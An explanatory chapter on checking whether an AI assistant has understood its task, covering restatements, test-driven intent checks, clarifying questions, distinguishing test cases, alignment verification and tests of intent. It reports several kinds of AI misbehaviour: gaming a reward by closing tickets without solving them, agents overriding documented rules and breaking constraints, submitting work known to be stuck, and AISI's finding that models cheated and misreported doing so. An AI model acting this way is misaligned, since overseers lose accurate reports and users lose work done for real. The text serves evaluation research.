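People can tell in seconds whether an apology sounds sincere, but a program can't, so training on people's preferences suits that part of the work. A few demonstrations can first give the assistant a reasonable starting point. If raters have only five minutes to judge an answer that needs an hour, the company should give them more time or help, or not train on their approval.

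Refunds depend on company policy, so the manager should write down the rule and her reasons for it before anyone rates an answer. If she can list what a good reply requires, a rubric is enough. If new cases keep coming up that the list doesn't cover, the assistant needs to learn the reasons, with examples in which two of them conflict.

The engineers should then estimate how much harm a wrong lesson would do. Excessive apologising is a nuisance they can correct later, but an assistant that has learned to admit liability to a customer's lawyer could cost the company more than it saves. For messages like the lawyer's, the company should not award the point per solved ticket during training, and should instead give the assistant full credit for passing the message to a person.

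## Asking the system: restatements, questions, plans and agreed examples

Suppose the support company has trained its assistant and now wants it to handle a new kind of complaint. The manager writes, "Refund customers we have charged twice." Before the assistant touches anyone's account, she can find out how it has read that sentence. She can have it restate the task, ask her about anything missing, submit a plan, or propose concrete examples for her to accept or reject. (Asking a model after a bad action whether the action matched the user's wishes has a different purpose, which is to tell misunderstanding from disregard.)

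### Restating the task

To get a restatement, the manager asks the assistant to explain the job in its own words, including what counts as finished, what it must not do and which cases it would leave to a person. The answer helps only if it goes beyond her wording. "I will refund customers you have charged twice" just repeats her instruction, so she can't check it for misunderstandings. If the assistant instead says "When I see two equal charges on the same day, I will refund the second", she can point out that some customers buy the same thing twice.

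A wrong restatement is good evidence of a misreading, but a correct one is weak evidence that the assistant will do the right thing. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models nearly always defined a concept correctly but still often misapplied it, which they call "Potemkin understanding". The assistant could define a duplicate charge correctly and then refund a customer for the second of two lamps she bought. This is probably because a model can write a good paraphrase from the wording of the instruction alone.

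They also tried a stricter test, in which a model had to define the concept and then classify several examples correctly before they asked it ten more questions. After the system restates the task, the manager can likewise ask it about specific cases, such as whether a customer who ordered two identical lamps an hour apart and paid £30 for each gets a refund.

### Agreeing on examples

Software researchers have turned this idea into a procedure. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that appeared more than once. A single worked example distinguishes these two readings, while the restatement "I will remove the duplicates" fits both.

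*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two universities that finds such examples automatically. A language model writes several candidate programs for the user's request and several tests, each pairing an input with an expected output. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and shows the user the test that best divides the candidates. She answers that the test matches what she meant, that it doesn't, or that its input makes no sense. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with her answer and asks again, until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests. She ends up with a ranked list of programs and a set of approved tests, which she can run again whenever the code changes.

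If *n*₊ candidates pass a test and *n*₋ fail it, the test's score is

min(*n*₊, *n*₋) / max(*n*₊, *n*₋).

With ten candidates, a test that splits them five to five scores 1, one that splits them eight to two scores 0.25, and one that all ten pass scores 0. When the split is even, either answer rules out half the candidates, so a few questions can narrow down a long list.

In one case, a user wants a function that accepts "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". TiCoder prompts her to say whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". She says no, because she meant exactly two sequences, which her description didn't specify.

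According to Lahiri, who helped develop TiCoder, fifteen programmers in a user study judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with the system and 40% without it, and reported significantly less mental effort when using it. The effect was large, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems. In a larger test with simulated users, the share of problems for which the first suggested program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points within five answers. The simulated users consulted a reference solution, so they never made the mistakes a real programmer might.

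The number of questions seems tolerable. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), which describes an earlier version of TiCoder, reports that the first proposed test matched the user's intent for 61% of the problems in one benchmark and 73% in another. Within ten tests, the figures rose to 87% and 96%.

The support manager could use the same method without any code. The engineers would have the assistant draft several policies for double charges, find complaints that the policies handle differently, and show her those. But if all the drafts contain the same misreading, every test that would expose it scores 0, and she never sees those tests. For example, if no draft covers the case where the customer's bank has already returned the money, the examples won't show her that it's missing. Fakhoury and colleagues also warn that the method may fail when users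 can't judge the tests, for instance because they need elaborate supporting software.

A few examples don't cover every case, so developers may also want a general rule that they can check automatically. The rule can be wrong too, and Lahiri points out that only the user can say whether it is right. He recommends testing whether the rule is sound, meaning that it accepts every correct result, and complete, meaning that it rejects incorrect ones. To estimate completeness, engineers take examples with known correct outputs, alter the outputs, and count how many altered outputs the rule rejects.

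Expert reviewers had given a "strong" rating to a rule for finding the elements that two lists share. The rule required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but automated testing showed that an empty result always satisfies it. The support company would make the same mistake if it checked only that every refund the assistant paid was owed, because an assistant that never paid a refund would pass.

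### Requirements the user doesn't know about

Restatements and agreed examples compare the system's reading of a task with the user's, so they can't reveal a requirement the user has overlooked. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation, TiGanEval.

In the main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner tells an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that does exactly as told will charge customers twice. It could restate the instruction perfectly, and the owner would approve the restatement.

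Liu and colleagues distinguish three sets of requirements. The stated requirements are those in the owner's instruction, here to retry the payment. The true requirements are what the job needs to succeed, which includes charging each order exactly once. The inferred requirements are the agent's estimate of the true ones, based on the instruction and what it finds in the project. The true requirements are slightly broader than what we would usually call the intended task, because the owner may recognise some of them only after something goes wrong, but any shop owner would want to avoid charging customers twice.

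The researchers examined 100 conversations between programmers and coding agents from the SWE-chat collection. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have used evidence such as the state of the project or an earlier error message to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

TiGanEval has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each has five true requirements, all of which the agent can discover from code, records or experiments. The short version of the instruction covers none of the five in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. A language model plays the owner, who has only partial knowledge. If the agent asks about something the owner doesn't know, the owner says so and tells the agent to find out from the project. When a submission fails, the owner reports a visible consequence,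 such as a customer being charged twice, and the agent may try again. It can make up to four submissions in total.

An agent succeeds only if it meets all five requirements. The table gives success rates for the eight frontier models.

| Model | Full instruction, one submission | Partial instruction, first submission | Partial instruction, after four submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
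| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8% | 4.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9% | 3.1% | 23.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8% | 18.8% | 45.3% |

The models' first submissions scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. The all-or-nothing measure exaggerates this drop. An agent that met each of the five requirements 80% of the time, independently, would meet all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Measured by individual requirements, GPT-5.6-Sol still dropped 40 points, from 88.8% with the full instruction to 48.8% with the partial one.

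The research tasks were harder, and GPT-5.6-Sol completed none of them from a partial instruction. When an agent overlooks a software requirement, it often sees a failure when it runs the program. Nothing crashes if it overlooks a research requirement, such as the need for a control group, so it has to find the requirement by reading the records.

The agents' general instructions also mattered. When the researchers told agents to treat the owner's messages as evidence about what the project needed, the agents met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first submission than when they had to follow the messages literally. The literal instructions forbade any inference, so the gain over an ordinary prompt would probably be smaller. But it takes little effort for the support manager to tell the assistant that her instruction may be incomplete and that it should check the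 billing records.

Reporting failures to an agent often didn't fix them. Across all tasks, the frontier models met between 37% and 59% of the requirements reported as unmet by their next submission. A report describes one symptom, and the agent still has to work out the rule behind it. In one task, an owner wanted a nightly check for unexpected changes to the company's servers. One unstated requirement was that a problem that cleared up and later came back should get a new entry, so the person on duty would notice it. GPT-5.6-Luna met one of the five requirements on its first submission, then three, four and finally all five as the owner reported problems. GPT-5.6-Sol met two on its first submission and never met more than two.

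Liu and colleagues then audited 100 failed attempts from all twelve models that they had tested, including four small ones. In 72 of them, the agent had mishandled evidence that was available:

| What went wrong | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own | 25 |
| The agent's own test run displayed the violation, but the agent didn't fix it | 21 |
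| The agent fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 |

In another 24 attempts the agent broke down, for example by repeating the same action, and in 4 it damaged something that had worked. So the usual problem was not a lack of information or of skill at carrying out the work. A better conversation with the owner would not have helped much with the 46 cases in the first two rows, because the documents or the agent's own test results already contained the answer.

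### Reviewing a plan

A plan can reveal such mistakes before they do damage. The assistant first investigates without being able to change anything, then writes down what it intends to do, why, and how it will check each step. The manager reads the plan and approves or corrects it. If the plan is "find two equal charges, refund the second, e-mail the customer", she may notice that it has no step for checking whether the customer placed two orders.

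TiGanEval tested planning on three models by withholding the editing tools until the agent had saved a plan. Requiring a plan did not improve the models' performance.

| Model | Success without plan → with plan | Requirements met without plan → with plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3.1% → 3.1% | 41.6% → 45.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 21.9% → 17.2% | 68.8% → 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25.0% → 21.9% | 66.3% → 55.0% |

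The agents often stopped investigating too early, wrote a plan that covered only part of the task, and then followed it. An agent without a plan might have found the missing requirements while editing.

This experiment is evidence against planning as a way for an agent to catch its own mistakes. It is weaker evidence about plan review, because the agent began work as soon as it had saved the plan and nobody else read it. An experienced owner might have seen "retry the payment after a timeout" and asked what would happen if the first payment had gone through. But the owner in these tasks didn't know about the lost confirmations and could easily have approved the plan.

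A plan is more useful to reviewers if the agent must name the record or rule behind each step and list its assumptions separately. A manager can then spot a step with no source even without knowing the right answer. This would address the most common failure in the audit, in which agents substituted their own rules for documented ones. The manager should also compare the finished work with the plan, since a plan, like a restatement, only describes what the agent will do.

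### Asking, assuming and not noticing

An agent with incomplete instructions can ask about the gap, state an assumption and carry on, or fail to notice the gap. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) counted how often each happened with three research agents, which search the web and write long reports. They took detailed questions and removed the scope, the technical terms and the user's preferences about the answer.

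When all of these details were removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of its runs, depending on the set of questions. The other two agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked in 2% or fewer. In 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and the set of questions, the agent showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. In the rest, the agent stated an assumption and answered based on it.

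Checking a report's references would have done little to reveal that it had answered the wrong question. One question was about a drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Overall, removing details did not significantly affect how often the cited sources supported the claims.

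In three of four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed the gap. This doesn't mean that stating assumptions does harm. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the more serious gaps, and that milder ones may be easy to fill with a sensible guess. Stating an assumption also lets the user correct it, but nobody in the experiment did, and it is useful only if somebody reads it before relying on the rest of the answer.

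### What questions can recover

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated how much agents would gain if users answered their questions. They prepared 48 computer tasks, each with a full instruction and six incomplete ones. In the incomplete ones, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or a constraint on what the agent may do was ambiguous or missing. Five models, each running in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), made 20,160 attempts.

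The agents got no reply when they asked questions, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with that agent's average result on the same task with the full instruction. If an agent asked in 20% of its runs, failed in all of those, and succeeded 75% of the time with full instructions, its estimated gain would be 0.2 × 75, or 15 percentage points. The estimates are probably too high, because the method assumes that users answer fully and that the agent then works as well as if it had known everything from the start.

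Questions would have raised the completion rate by an estimated 15.4 points when the goal was unclear, 8.0 points when the context was unclear, and only 1.2 points when a constraint was unclear. The last figure needs some care, because agents with an unclear constraint already finished nearly as often as agents with full instructions but often broke the constraint. When the instruction omitted the constraint altogether, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks but broke the constraint in every task they completed. Questions would have raised the share of runs that respected unclear or missing constraints by only 4.5 points, to about 30%.

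Agents rarely ask when a constraint is unclear, probably because they can finish the task without knowing it. An assistant gets stuck if it doesn't know which complaints to handle, but it can pay a £150 refund without knowing that the limit is £100. Huang and colleagues advise users to state permissions and limits first. The support manager should write down what the assistant may not do, even if she leaves other details for it to ask about.

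### Asking too little and too much

An agent that asks fifty questions per task will discover most of what is missing, but answering them may be as much work for the manager as doing the task herself. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured both asking too few questions and asking too many in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They created three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks by removing a necessary detail, making a request ambiguous or adding a contradiction. They chose gaps that an agent couldn't fill by searching or guessing. A simulated colleague supplied the missing information, but only in reply to a question about that gap.

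Recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolved by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that concerned a real gap. The combined score, Ask-F1, is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that resolves four of five gaps with fifty questions, of which four are relevant, has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so it scores only 14.5%. These were the results on the database tasks, where success means that at least one of three attempts worked:

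| Model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The two GPT models asked too few questions, while Gemini found more of the gaps but wasted almost two questions in three. On the programming tasks, no model succeeded more than 9.4% of the time when it had to ask. Trinh and colleagues also classified the reasons for failure, and in 45% of one class of Claude's failures, Claude recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. So noticing a gap and asking about it are separate skills, and a developer may have to train both.

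Training can improve how well a model asks questions. The researchers gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Practice on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

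A question's content matters as well. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from software bug reports, which cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Details of the error itself appeared to matter most, although the differences between types of information were uncertain. Users could usually answer questions about what they had seen, such as which address appeared in an error message, but not about the program's internal workings. Asking more questions often didn't help, partly because useless answers cluttered the agent's instructions. A small model that the researchers trained to ask relevant, answerable questions matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

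### Early questions and late ones

Some gaps only become visible during the work, so questions collected beforehand can miss them. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the database tasks and ask questions without opening the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. The support assistant likewise may not discover that the company has two kinds of refund until it looks in the billing system.

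Waiting to ask can also waste work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that takes thirty steps to build a report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. To measure the effect of such delays, they withheld a piece of information from agents and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected work. The figures below are the chances that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

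| What was missing | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tasks with tools | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, short tasks with tools | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |

On the short tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work gave almost the full benefit, but learning it after 30% gave only about a quarter. Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents should confirm the goal within their first few actions. Timing mattered much less in code repair, where even a very late answer helped. A third set, of simulated office tasks, was so hard that timing made little difference. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but asking early about the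 goal was never clearly worse.

On their own, the models didn't ask at that point. In 100 office sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 (on average 43% of the way through), Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 (about halfway through), and Gemini 3 Flash asked in none.

These results suggest that the agent should first take a short, read-only look at the relevant records, then ask about the goal and the limits before it changes anything. It can ask about particular inputs when it reaches them.

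### A rule for when to ask

A question can be informative and still not be worth asking. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must choose between two flights with the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about her but wouldn't help with the choice. Asking when she needs to arrive could decide it. The paper defines the value of a question as the expected result if the agent asks, including the burden of asking, minus the expected result if it carries on without asking. The agent asks only when it predicts that this value is positive.

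For the support company, the comparison from assistance games is enough, as long as it allows for answers that don't help. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong guess, *a* the chance that asking would prevent the mistake, and *c* the cost of interrupting someone. The assistant should ask if

*p* × *a* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an interruption costs £2 of the manager's time.

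| Uncertainty | *p* | *a* | *L* | Expected saving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to begin with "Hi" or "Dear" | 40% | 100% | £0.10 | £0.04 | Carry on |
| Whether a repeated £80 charge was a second order | 10% | 90% | £80 | £7.20 | Ask |
| How to answer a customer's lawyer | 5% | 90% | £20,000 | £900 | Ask |

If the assistant can look up the second order itself, it should do that before asking anyone. Factor *a* also covers questions the manager can't answer. Asking the shop owner whether timed-out payments had gone through wouldn't have helped, because the owner didn't know the answer, which was in the logs.

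One answer can also settle many cases. If the assistant has a 20% chance of misreading a rule and each mistake costs £1, asking about a single ticket saves at most 20p on average. If the same rule applies to 500 tickets, asking once saves up to £100 on average. This is a good reason to ask about general rules early and leave the unusual details of individual tickets for later.

Stating an assumption makes sense when a mistake is easy to reverse and someone will read the assumption before it causes harm. For example, the assistant can write "I have assumed that you want the refund on your original card" in a message that the customer will see before the refund goes through. Writing this only in a log that nobody reads is no better than leaving the assumption unstated.

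The rule's weak point is that the assistant has to estimate *p*. An assistant that hasn't noticed a gap will act as if *p* were zero, and then no loss, however large, will make it ask. Where *L* is very large or the action can't be undone, the company should therefore require a person's approval however confident the assistant is. This applies to large refunds, account deletions and letters to lawyers.

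## Designing test cases that separate the intended task from other readings

Even if the assistant's restatements, plans and agreed examples all look right, the manager still doesn't know what it will do with a real customer. To find out, she needs distinguishing cases, which are situations where two readings of the task call for different behaviour.

### From wrong readings to test cases

The engineers list the plausible wrong readings of the task. For each one, they look for a situation where it calls for different behavior than the intended reading does, and write down what the assistant should do there. They do all of this before running the assistant.

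The earlier steps supply most of the other readings to test. The reward audit showed that closing a ticket could earn a point without solving anything, nearly all the training tickets had the same solution, and some raters favoured whatever pleased the customer.

| Wrong reading | Distinguishing case | What the assistant should do | What it does under the wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close tickets | The customer can't test the fix until Thursday | Leave the ticket open and check on Thursday | Reply politely and close it |
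| Send everyone a reset link | The customer can't log in because the company has suspended her account over a failed payment | Explain the failed payment | Send a reset link |
| Agree with the customer | The customer says the company charged him twice, but he placed two orders | Show him the two orders | Refund the second charge |

An engineer has to write down the expected behaviour before she reads the assistant's reply, because once she has read a fluent reply she can easily persuade herself that it was what she wanted. Writing it down first also exposes gaps in the specification. If two people at the company disagree about what the assistant should do with the suspended account, the manager has to settle that before anyone can mark the answer.

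Each case also needs a control, an ordinary ticket that requires the same skills but has the same correct response under every reading. The assistant has to look up purchases to handle the customer with two orders. If it also can't find a customer's purchases when he only wants a copy of a receipt, its failure on the test ticket doesn't show that it misread the task. The test ticket and its control should be as similar as possible in length, tone and wording, so that only the relevant fact differs.

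### How much a test case can show

Suppose the engineers consider it equally likely that the assistant has learned to solve problems or to close tickets. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds in favour of solving by

P(result | solving) / P(result | closing).

When a ticket is about a forgotten password, the system would send a reset link and close the ticket under either reading, so this ratio is 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 for each of a thousand such tickets leaves them even.

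Now suppose the engineers run three distinguishing cases. In each, an assistant that solves problems would do the right thing 95% of the time, and one that closes tickets would do it 10% of the time. Each pass multiplies the odds that the assistant solves problems by 9.5, so three passes raise them from even to 9.5³, or about 857 to 1. A failure divides the odds by 18, because its probability is 5% under one reading and 90% under the other. Two passes and one failure leave the odds at only about 5 to 1. The engineers should therefore investigate even a single failure rather than only average it in with the passes.

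The engineers can estimate the 95% from how often good staff handle such tickets correctly. For the 10%, they can train a copy of the assistant to close tickets for points and count how often it does the right thing by accident. In CoinRun, for instance, many coins lay on the path of an agent that wasn't looking for them. If the wrong aim led to the right action 80% of the time, each pass would multiply the odds by less than 1.2, and the engineers would need about 40 passes in a row to match three passes at 10%.

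The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent under each reading. If all three customers write "please keep this ticket open", an assistant that otherwise closes every ticket might pass all three because it has learned to obey that phrase. In the extreme, three such passes provide no more evidence than one. The odds compare only two readings. An assistant that agrees with whatever the customer says would also leave those tickets open, so these passes can't rule out that reading.

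The company needs a random sample of tickets to estimate how often the assistant fails in ordinary work, because distinguishing cases don't show this. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* random tickets is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 tickets, this is about 5%. So if 300 random tickets produce no failures, the company can say with 95% confidence that the assistant fails on at most about 1% of tickets. In a backlog of four thousand, that could still mean about 40 failures. To lower this limit to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 random tickets without a failure.

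This limit holds only for tickets like those in the sample. If one ticket in a thousand comes from a lawyer, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. The company therefore needs random tickets to estimate how often the assistant makes mistakes, and tickets designed to find out what it is trying to do.

### A driving test for robots

For simple robots, a tester can choose questions that prove a robot's aims are acceptable if it passes. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) wanted a test that a person could give to any robot, like a driving test, with as few questions as possible.

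They measure everything by the human's own reward. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the most total reward that any policy could expect from state *s* onwards, with later rewards counting less, and let *V*^π′(*s*) be what the robot's policy π′ would get. The robot is ε-aligned if

*V*\*(*s*) − *V*^π′(*s*) ≤ ε for every state *s*.

Because the condition covers every state, good work in common situations can't make up for a disaster in a rare one. If ε is 0, the robot is exactly aligned.

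A robot can behave as the human wants without having her exact reward. If it values everything twice as much as she does, for example, it will behave the same way. Brown and colleagues therefore look for the set of all rewards *R*′ whose best policies are all best under the human's reward *R*, written OPT(*R*′) ⊆ OPT(*R*). The condition covers all of the robot's best policies because the robot might follow any of them. If it gives every outcome a reward of zero, every policy is optimal, including the human's favourite, and the robot might do anything.

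To test whether a reward belongs to this set, they assume that it is a weighted sum of features, as in inverse reward design. For each state *s*, they compare an action *a* that is best for the human with an action *b* that isn't. Let Φ(*s*,*a*) be the list of features that the robot can expect to collect if it takes *a* and then follows the human's best policy. A robot with weights *w*′ passes if

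*w*′ᵀ(Φ(*s*,*a*) − Φ(*s*,*b*)) > 0

for every such comparison. If we plot the possible weights as points in space, each inequality keeps the points on one side of a plane, which mathematicians call a half-space. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities lie in the region where the half-spaces overlap. Requiring more than 0, and not just at least 0, excludes the robot that is indifferent to everything.

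Many of these inequalities are redundant. A computer can test each one by removing it and checking whether the others still imply it. In one example, a robot has to cross an island drawn as a grid. The human's reward is 50 for the green goal, −1 for each white square of land and −50 for each blue square of water. Once the redundant inequalities are removed, only two questions remain: whether the robot would rather reach the goal or visit more land, and whether it would rather cross land or water. A robot that meets the assumptions and answers both correctly is provably aligned on this island.

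This simplified version ignores discounting. The first question compares a route that enters the goal with one that enters a land square instead. The second compares a route that goes around the water over three land squares with one that cuts across one water square. Each margin is the robot's total for the correct route minus its total for the other, and the robot passes if both margins are positive.

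| | Goal | Land | Water | Margin, question 1 | Margin, question 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | −1 | −50 | 51 | 47 | |
| Robot A | 10 | −2 | −20 | 12 | 14 | Passes |
| Robot B | 50 | −1 | 0 | 51 | −3 | Fails |

Robot A shares none of the human's three numbers, and robot B shares two. But robot B doesn't avoid water, so it would take the shortcut. Comparing the numbers would have favoured the wrong robot.

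### When the human can't write down the reward

Most people can't list the weights behind their preferences, so Brown and colleagues tried a version in a driving simulator where a person only says which of two short drives is better. An algorithm estimates the person's reward from these answers, then builds the test from the same questions. It removes duplicate and redundant questions, and any whose two drives differ by less than ε. Without this last step, a robot could fail over a difference that hardly matters, much as the support assistant could fail for writing "Hi" instead of "Dear".

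With a simulated human, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of these needed only six of the 100 questions the simulated human had answered. More answers made the tests more accurate, but accuracy improved little beyond 50 answers.

A pilot with real human answers, which the researchers supplied themselves, reached 72% accuracy at the most favourable setting of ε. Guessing would have been right about half the time, because the researchers had aimed for a roughly even mix of aligned and misaligned robots. To decide which robots were really aligned, they looked at one drive by each and judged whether it seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified", since a robot can drive sensibly on one route and badly in situations that don't arise on it. The pilot shows that the method can work to some extent with human answers, but it doesn't show how well the method works.

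### Two environments for every other

Passing a test in one environment doesn't normally prove anything about another. But Brown and colleagues prove that testing in two specially built environments can be enough for all environments with the same states and human reward, even if the actions, their effects and the starting points differ.

They first rescale the human's reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1. On the island, water becomes 0, the goal becomes 1 and land becomes 0.49. In every state except the best and worst, the robot must either stay where it is or take a gamble that sends it to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise. A robot that values land at 0.49 should stay if α is 0.44 and gamble if α is 0.54.

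The first environment sets α slightly below the human's value for every state, and the second sets it slightly above. If the robot always chooses to stay in the first environment and always chooses to gamble in the second, its value for each state must lie between the two settings of α. With a margin of 0.05 on either side and a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's total reward can be at most 1 below the best possible, on a scale where the maximum is 10. This follows from the paper's condition that the margin be no more than ε(1 − γ)/2.

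This test is longer than it sounds. The robot has to give its choice for every state in both environments, and for a support assistant a "state" would be any conversation it might have. The company also can't put a customer in a situation where the assistant must gamble between the best and worst possible outcomes. In practice, testers learn most about what a system values by offering choices just on either side of the point where its decision should change. If the refund limit is £100, tickets for £95 and £105 reveal more than tickets for £5 and £5,000.

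### Features, rationality and honest answers

The proofs depend on assumptions that a language model may not meet. One is that the human and the robot share the same features. On the island, the robot can care only about the goal, land and water. If it also cared about shells, and both routes in each question passed the same number of shells, its answers would not show that it did. Brown and colleagues reply that a feature can be arbitrarily complicated, that a neural network can learn it, and that newer methods let a robot detect when its own features can't explain what a person wants. But nobody has a full list of what a support assistant responds to. It might behave differently when a customer is angry or when a message looks like a test.

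The proofs also assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes the best action according to its own reward, so the tester can predict its behaviour in new states from a few answers. Language models are less consistent. They can define a concept and then misapply it, and an assistant might similarly say that it prefers the careful reply and then send the careless one. Engineers should therefore observe what the assistant does in the situation as well as ask which action it prefers.

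Finally, a preference question is useful only if the robot answers truthfully. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has tested models for cheating, which it defines as pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means. Every model it tested for this attempted to cheat, and the models did not reliably report it when asked. A model that gives a false account of its actions could also answer a preference question falsely.

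Testers can instead ignore what the robot says and watch what it does. This removes the need for honest answers, but Brown and colleagues show that no finite number of observed actions can prove a robot is exactly aligned if the tester knows nothing about how it chooses. A robot that acts at random could choose correctly every time anyone looks. More realistically, a robot that makes the wrong choice 1% of the time has a 60% chance of making no mistake in 50 observations. Testers could check a small environment completely if they could read the exact probability of every action in every state, but observing an action shows only what the robot did that time.

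Action tests can still provide good evidence if testers choose the situations well. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them in random grid worlds:

- Testing the states where a typical action is much worse than the best one needed more questions as the grid grew, even when the human's wishes stayed equally simple, because many of these states tested the same thing.
- Testing one state for each non-redundant inequality needed far fewer questions, but let more misaligned robots pass.
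- Testing every state along a few routes chosen to teach the human's reward was nearly always accurate, and the number of questions fell between those of the other two methods.

The support company could easily make the first mistake with fifty tickets about large refunds, which may all test the same limit. It would learn more by replacing most of them with tickets about suspended accounts, shared accounts and customers who placed two orders.

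### Securing the aim in advance

Another way to find out what a system is aiming at is to achieve the supposed aim for it and see whether it keeps working. If the assistant works only to get tickets closed, it should stop working on a ticket that has already been closed.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome of its action if, had that outcome been guaranteed anyway, another action would have been at least as good for it. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays £20,000 and the garage is worth £5,000 to him, so burning it leaves him £15,000 better off. If the insurer were going to pay regardless, he would gain £20,000 by leaving the garage alone, so he intended to get the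 money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed regardless, leaving the garage alone would gain him nothing and he would still prefer the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would.

People often act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help others, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, and none of these alone would be enough to make her give. Guaranteeing just one of them may not change what she does. The full definition therefore lets the tester guarantee several outcomes together, but requires the smallest set that would make another action as good. This requirement excludes side effects, such as the newsletter the charity sends her.

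The definition also counts the means to an end as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there.

Nobody can observe a language model's utility directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a definition of intent based on behaviour, in which a system intended an outcome if it changes what it does once the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this definition agrees with the one based on utility if the system responds optimally to every change in its situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

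They tried this informally on GPT-4. When a user thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it said he should chew an aspirin if he wasn't allergic. This suggests the first answer was meant to get him medical help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said "banana", but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

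The engineers can use the same method to separate three readings of the support task:

| What is already secured | Assistant that solves problems | Assistant that closes tickets | Assistant that sends links by habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket is closed, but the customer still can't log in | Keeps working | Does nothing more | Sends a link |
| The customer can log in again, but the ticket is open | Confirms this and closes it | Closes it | Sends a link |

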